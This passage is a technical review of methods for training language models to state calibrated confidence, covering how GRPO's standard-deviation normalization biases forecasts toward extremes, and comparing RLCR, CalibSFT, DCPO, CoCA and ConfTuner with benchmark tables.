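Without division by the standard deviation, the 0.9 forecast loses four times as much on a miss as it gains on a success, so the average update correctly makes it less likely. With division, the better of two responses always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference between them, because the standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them. The 0.9 forecast scores better 70% of the time and worse 30% of the time, so it gets 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 on average, and the update makes it more likely.

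The same happens with forecasts of 0.2 and 0.3, or 0.95 and 0.97, under both the Brier and logarithmic scores. The forecasts keep moving until they reach the top of the scale, or the bottom if the event's probability is below 0.5. A model rewarded with −|q − z| would behave the same way, so the division in effect makes a proper score improper.

For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive an approximation. A forecast q has an average advantage of about

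p · (f(q) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) · (g(q) − μ₀)/σ₀,

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards when the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same when it doesn't. If the forecasts are spread evenly over the whole scale, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and the division does no harm. Once the forecasts gather above 0.5, σ₀ becomes the larger of the two, and the division shrinks the penalty for a miss more than the payment for a success. The bias grows as the forecasts become more overconfident, so it feeds itself.

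For a score to reward honest confidence, the slopes of f and g must be in the ratio (1 − q) to q, ignoring signs. When the forecasts lie close together around q, σ₁ and σ₀ are in that same ratio, so dividing by them cancels the ratio that made the score proper. The remaining push is proportional to p − (1 − p), as with two forecasts.

Bereket and Leskovec tested this with the logarithmic score, first in a simulation. They generated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each category with its own random probability of "yes", and trained a minimal model to choose a number from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real biology experiments. The model had to state, as a percentage from 1 to 99, how likely it was that suppressing a certain gene would strongly affect a certain pattern of gene activity. They compared GRPO with PPO and with RLOO, which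 uses the mean reward of the other responses in the group as its baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

| Update | Simulation: ECE | Simulation: AUROC | Biology: ECE | Biology: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

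In the simulation, GRPO ended at 0.01 for every category with a probability below one half and at 0.99 for all the others. Limiting the size of each update, as PPO does, made no difference to calibration. The biology comparison is slightly unfair to GRPO because the researchers picked the best checkpoint for the other three methods and took GRPO's from the same step, although its reward on validation questions had begun to fall much earlier. A trainer who watched that reward would have stopped sooner and had a less overconfident model.

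Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages for the Brier score and found the same bias, but did not train a model with that score. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues had trained one a few months earlier, in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). Their model had 14 billion parameters and was trained on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on real events. It received each question once, in chronological order, with news headlines from before the forecast date, and wrote four responses to each.

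With the division, 39.3% of its forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. The written reasoning suggests that many of these extreme forecasts were bad, though some events are nearly certain and justify one. For example, one response gave a probability of 1 with the caveat "unless I'm missing something".

Removing the division sometimes caused the model to switch between English and Chinese mid-sentence or write gibberish, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text when training on about 100,000 questions. With these penalties, GRPO without the division reduced calibration error from 0.089 before training to 0.054.

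Forecasting of this kind is now a common use of these methods. *FutureWorld* (2026) and *Do Your Own Research* (2026) both train forecasting agents with GRPO and a Brier reward, and *Do Your Own Research* uses eight attempts at each question.

### When answers in a group get different marks

In ordinary question answering, each response gives its own answer and is graded separately. A group usually contains both right and wrong answers, and dividing by a single standard deviation then rescales the rewards for both by the same factor. Within the group, this preserves the ratio between the two rewards that honest confidence depends on.

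The problem returns when every answer in a group gets the same mark. Suppose a model solves a question 75% of the time and states a confidence of 0.7 in half of its responses and 0.8 in the other half, regardless of whether the answer is right. Both numbers are 0.05 from the true success rate, so they have the same expected reward under RLCR, and training should favor neither. But in about 10% of groups of eight, all the answers are right. In those groups, responses stating 0.8 earn 0.96 and those stating 0.7 earn 0.91.

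Without the division, the advantages are +0.025 and −0.025, and groups with more wrong answers than usual balance them out. The division increases these advantages fortyfold, to +1 and −1, but it multiplies the advantages in a group with six right answers and two wrong ones by only about 1.5. Groups with no right answer would have an equally large effect in the opposite direction, but they almost never occur at this success rate.

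Larger groups make this rarer. In groups of 32 responses, the size Damani and colleagues used, every response would be right only about once in 10,000 groups. They still dropped the division, following Turtel and colleagues, because they thought dropping it might help the model learn from extreme miscalibration. Wang and colleagues' formula for GRPO keeps the division, and in their runs, with groups of eight, RLCR still cut calibration error on maths by more than half. The division therefore seems much less harmful in question answering than in forecasting, though it still favours extreme numbers.

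### Numbers the model hardly ever writes

Reinforcement learning can reinforce a confidence value only if the model sometimes states it. Before training, the three open models that Wang and colleagues sampled stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, so they rarely produced the low values that are appropriate for hard questions.

To show what follows, Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified model that has finished its answer and picks a confidence from a list. It writes value i with probability πᵢ, and a separate adjustable parameter (a logit) controls each value. If uᵢ is the expected Brier payment for value i, and J is the average payment over all the values the model might write, the gradient on that value's logit is

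πᵢ · (uᵢ − J).

The bracket measures how much better the value scores than the model's current average, and πᵢ is how often the model writes that value. If the model almost never writes a value, the update barely makes it more likely, even if it would score much better.

Take an answer with p = 0.6 and a model that writes either 0.95 or 0.6. The honest number always earns 0.1225 more on average, but the gradient towards it depends heavily on how common it already is:

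| Responses that state 0.6 | Gradient on 0.6 | Groups of eight without a single 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.031 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.011 | 43% |
| 2% | 0.0024 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.00012 | 99% |

If no response in a group states a confidence of 0.6, the group provides no evidence that 0.6 would have been better. If training follows the exact gradient in this simplified model, halving the honest number's small starting probability roughly doubles the time it takes to become common.

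A real network has no separate parameter for each number, so an update that favours 0.85 over 0.95 probably makes 0.8 more likely too, and the model can work its way down in steps. The analysis gives a reason for training to be slow, but it doesn't show that training must fail. It would fit the runs in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, where Qwen3-14B's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for hundreds of steps.

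Wang and colleagues also tracked Qwen3-8B during RLCR training. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not rise, and it kept stating only a few different confidence values for each question. They conclude that it merely shifted between a few values to get the average right. In their test results, however, AUROC rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82 after it on the maths benchmarks, and from 0.66 to 0.69 on the general ones. The model evidently learned something about which answers were wrong, even though it used few confidence values.

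### Widening the range before reinforcement learning

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each training question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's mark, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 0.4, so a right response gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. They then replace the confidence stated in each response with its target and train the model to imitate the edited responses.

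The model imitates the stated confidence in every response, but it imitates the reasoning and answers only in correct responses, so it can learn to state low confidence in wrong answers without learning to produce them. The researchers pick the same number of responses for each target value. Otherwise, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1, from questions that the model never or always solved.

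The targets for a question average to its success rate, here 0.4. Wang and colleagues prove that this rate is still the best single number under any strictly proper loss. But the fine-tuning minimises an imitation loss, which has a different optimum. Leaving aside the balancing of targets, a model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would learn to write 0.7 in 40% of cases and 0.2 in the rest, and never 0.4. This would be a poor final result but a useful starting point, because reinforcement learning would have different numbers to compare.

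They tried CalibSFT with five methods on Qwen3-8B. These were RLCR, Rewarding Doubt (applied to a model already trained for correctness), C3RL, which also trains answers and confidence together, and two methods with separate signals, DCPO and CoCA, which the next part explains. Each entry gives the result without CalibSFT, then with it:

| Method | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | General: ECE | General: AUROC |
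|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

Every figure improved, and accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points on maths and 1.5 on the general benchmarks. Confidence also followed difficulty more closely, with the correlation between RLCR's average confidence and its accuracy across the eight maths benchmarks rising from 0.77 to 0.96. With Gemma4-E2B, a model from another family, CalibSFT lowered RLCR's average calibration error on six benchmarks from 0.23 to 0.12.

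Fine-tuning alone lowered the calibration error on maths to 0.14, matching RLCR, but AUROC on the general benchmarks fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

The results support the idea that concentrated confidence numbers hold training back, but they don't isolate that effect. CalibSFT also gives the model its success rate on each question, estimated from 50 attempts, and extra practice on correct solutions. Either could improve the results even if variety in those numbers made no difference.

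### One advantage for the whole response

RLCR computes one advantage per response and applies it to every token, so the confidence digits share the credit or blame for the answer, and the answer shares theirs. The alternative is to compute one advantage from correctness, for the reasoning and answer, and another from the Brier term, for the digits. Here are both for a group of four responses, before any division by the standard deviation:

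| Response | Shared: every token | Separate: answer | Separate: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, q = 0.3 | +0.34 | +0.50 | −0.16 |
| Right, q = 0.9 | +0.82 | +0.50 | +0.32 |
| Wrong, q = 0.05 | −0.17 | −0.50 | +0.33 |
| Wrong, q = 0.9 | −0.98 | −0.50 | −0.48 |

With a shared advantage, the update makes a stated confidence of 0.05 less likely after a wrong answer, even though it was nearly ideal, and makes 0.3 more likely after a right answer. As with a correctness-only reward, these errors cancel over many responses, so sharing the advantage adds noise to the confidence updates but doesn't bias them.

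Sharing the reward signal changes the incentive for the answer, because an honest answer then earns p² on average under RLCR instead of p. With separate signals, the answer tokens earn p again, so the incentive to improve on hard questions is no longer weak. As with masking, a deliberately wrong answer then has no advantage under any scoring rule, but the model also earns nothing for solving a problem in a way that makes mistakes easier to spot.

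Ma and colleagues separate the signals in the method described earlier, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). They justify it with a proof that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model whose right responses tend to state higher confidence than its wrong ones. Making the right responses more likely also raises the average confidence, which is already too high. Lowering the average means favouring responses that state low confidence, which are more often wrong. They conclude that the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in opposing directions.

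The proof has a gap because it defines calibration error by comparing average confidence with accuracy, but then differentiates as if accuracy stayed fixed. Suppose the model states 95% confidence in its correct responses and 85% in its incorrect ones. If the share of correct responses rises by one percentage point, accuracy also rises by one point but average confidence rises by only 0.1 points, so the model becomes less overconfident.

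Ma and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to RLCR's reward either, because that reward scores each stated confidence against whether its own answer was correct. At a confidence of q = 0.9, the Brier term is −0.01 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one, so it favours right answers in the case where Ma and colleagues expect a conflict. Noise and the weak incentive on hard questions are more likely reasons for RLCR's losses of accuracy.

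Separating the signals may still help, whatever the reason. Both Ma and colleagues and Wang and colleagues included DCPO in their maths runs with Qwen3-8B, each averaging over their own set of benchmarks:

| Method | Ma: right | Ma: ECE | Wang: right | Wang: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z alone | 57.4% | 0.37 | 64.2% | 0.32 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.14 | 65.3% | 0.14 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.13 | 64.7% | 0.12 |

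Ma and colleagues found that DCPO was four points more accurate than RLCR and about as well calibrated. Results on programming problems were similar, with an average accuracy of 51.5% for DCPO and 48.2% for RLCR. When they recombined the two signals without changing the rest of the method, accuracy on maths fell to 57.3% and calibration error doubled to 0.26.

In Wang and colleagues' runs, RLCR did not reduce accuracy, so DCPO had no loss to recover, and DCPO's AUROC was lower than RLCR's (0.78 against 0.82). Widening the margin between right and wrong answers also helped mainly where plain RLCR had made results worse.

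### Stating the confidence first

*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses separate signals, but its method, CoCA, has the model state its confidence before it answers. The stated confidence can then refer only to the question, so its target is the share of right answers in the group, and the confidence reward is minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and that share. Software gets the number after about ten tokens, compared with about 840 for RLCR on maths, and can send a hard question elsewhere before the model starts answering. The drawback on maths was a lower AUROC, 0.73 against RLCR's 0.85.

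They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths with shared and with separate signals:

| Signals | Maths: right | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Code: right | Code: ECE | Code: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 52.8% | 0.09 | 0.74 | 77.4% | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Separate | 49.9% | 0.12 | 0.73 | 77.5% | 0.15 | 0.74 |

Shared signals did slightly better on maths, while separate signals carried over much better to programming. The two differed little on factual questions. The maths average gives two small competition tests as much weight as two large ones, so the three-point accuracy gap may be due to chance. The programming result is stronger evidence and favours separate signals, but neither arrangement did better on every task.

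CoCA also still divides by the standard deviation, and all responses in a group share one target. The division again hides how much better one stated confidence is than another. Like the absolute difference in DCPO, this pulls the stated confidence towards the median of the possible group results instead of the mean. The effect matters far less than in forecasting because the target is a fraction rather than only 0 or 1.

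### Averaging over every number

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, does not sample the confidence at all. The model answers a question once and a grader marks the answer. A program then reads off the probability πᵢ that the model would write each whole percentage i from 0 to 100, and the loss is

sum over all i of πᵢ · (z − i/100)².

This is the average Brier penalty over all the confidence numbers the model might have written. A single answer therefore gives feedback on 101 numbers, while a sampled response gives feedback on one. For an answer with success probability p, the expected loss is a weighted average of the penalties for each number, so it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest p.

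Exact averaging removes the sampling noise but not the factor πᵢ. The gradient has the same form as in the analysis by Wang and colleagues, so a number the model rarely writes still gets only a small update, though it now gets one after every answer.

Training took four minutes on four graphics cards, with 2,000 HotpotQA questions and one response to each. The averages below cover HotpotQA and four other question sets:

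| Model | HotpotQA: ECE | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.11 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.62 → 0.69 |

This is a large improvement for Llama and took very few resources. Qwen2.5-7B remained badly overconfident even on the kind of question it was trained on, so a proper loss and an exact average don't guarantee that a model reaches the optimum. RLCR brought the base version of the same model to an error of 0.03 on HotpotQA, though with ten times as many questions and 32 responses to each.

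ConfTuner isn't designed to improve the answers, and it needs a short list of possible confidences. A program can sum over 101 confidence values, but not over every solution or analysis of uncertainty that a model might write before stating its confidence. Training those still requires sampling, which is noisy and misses some possible outputs.
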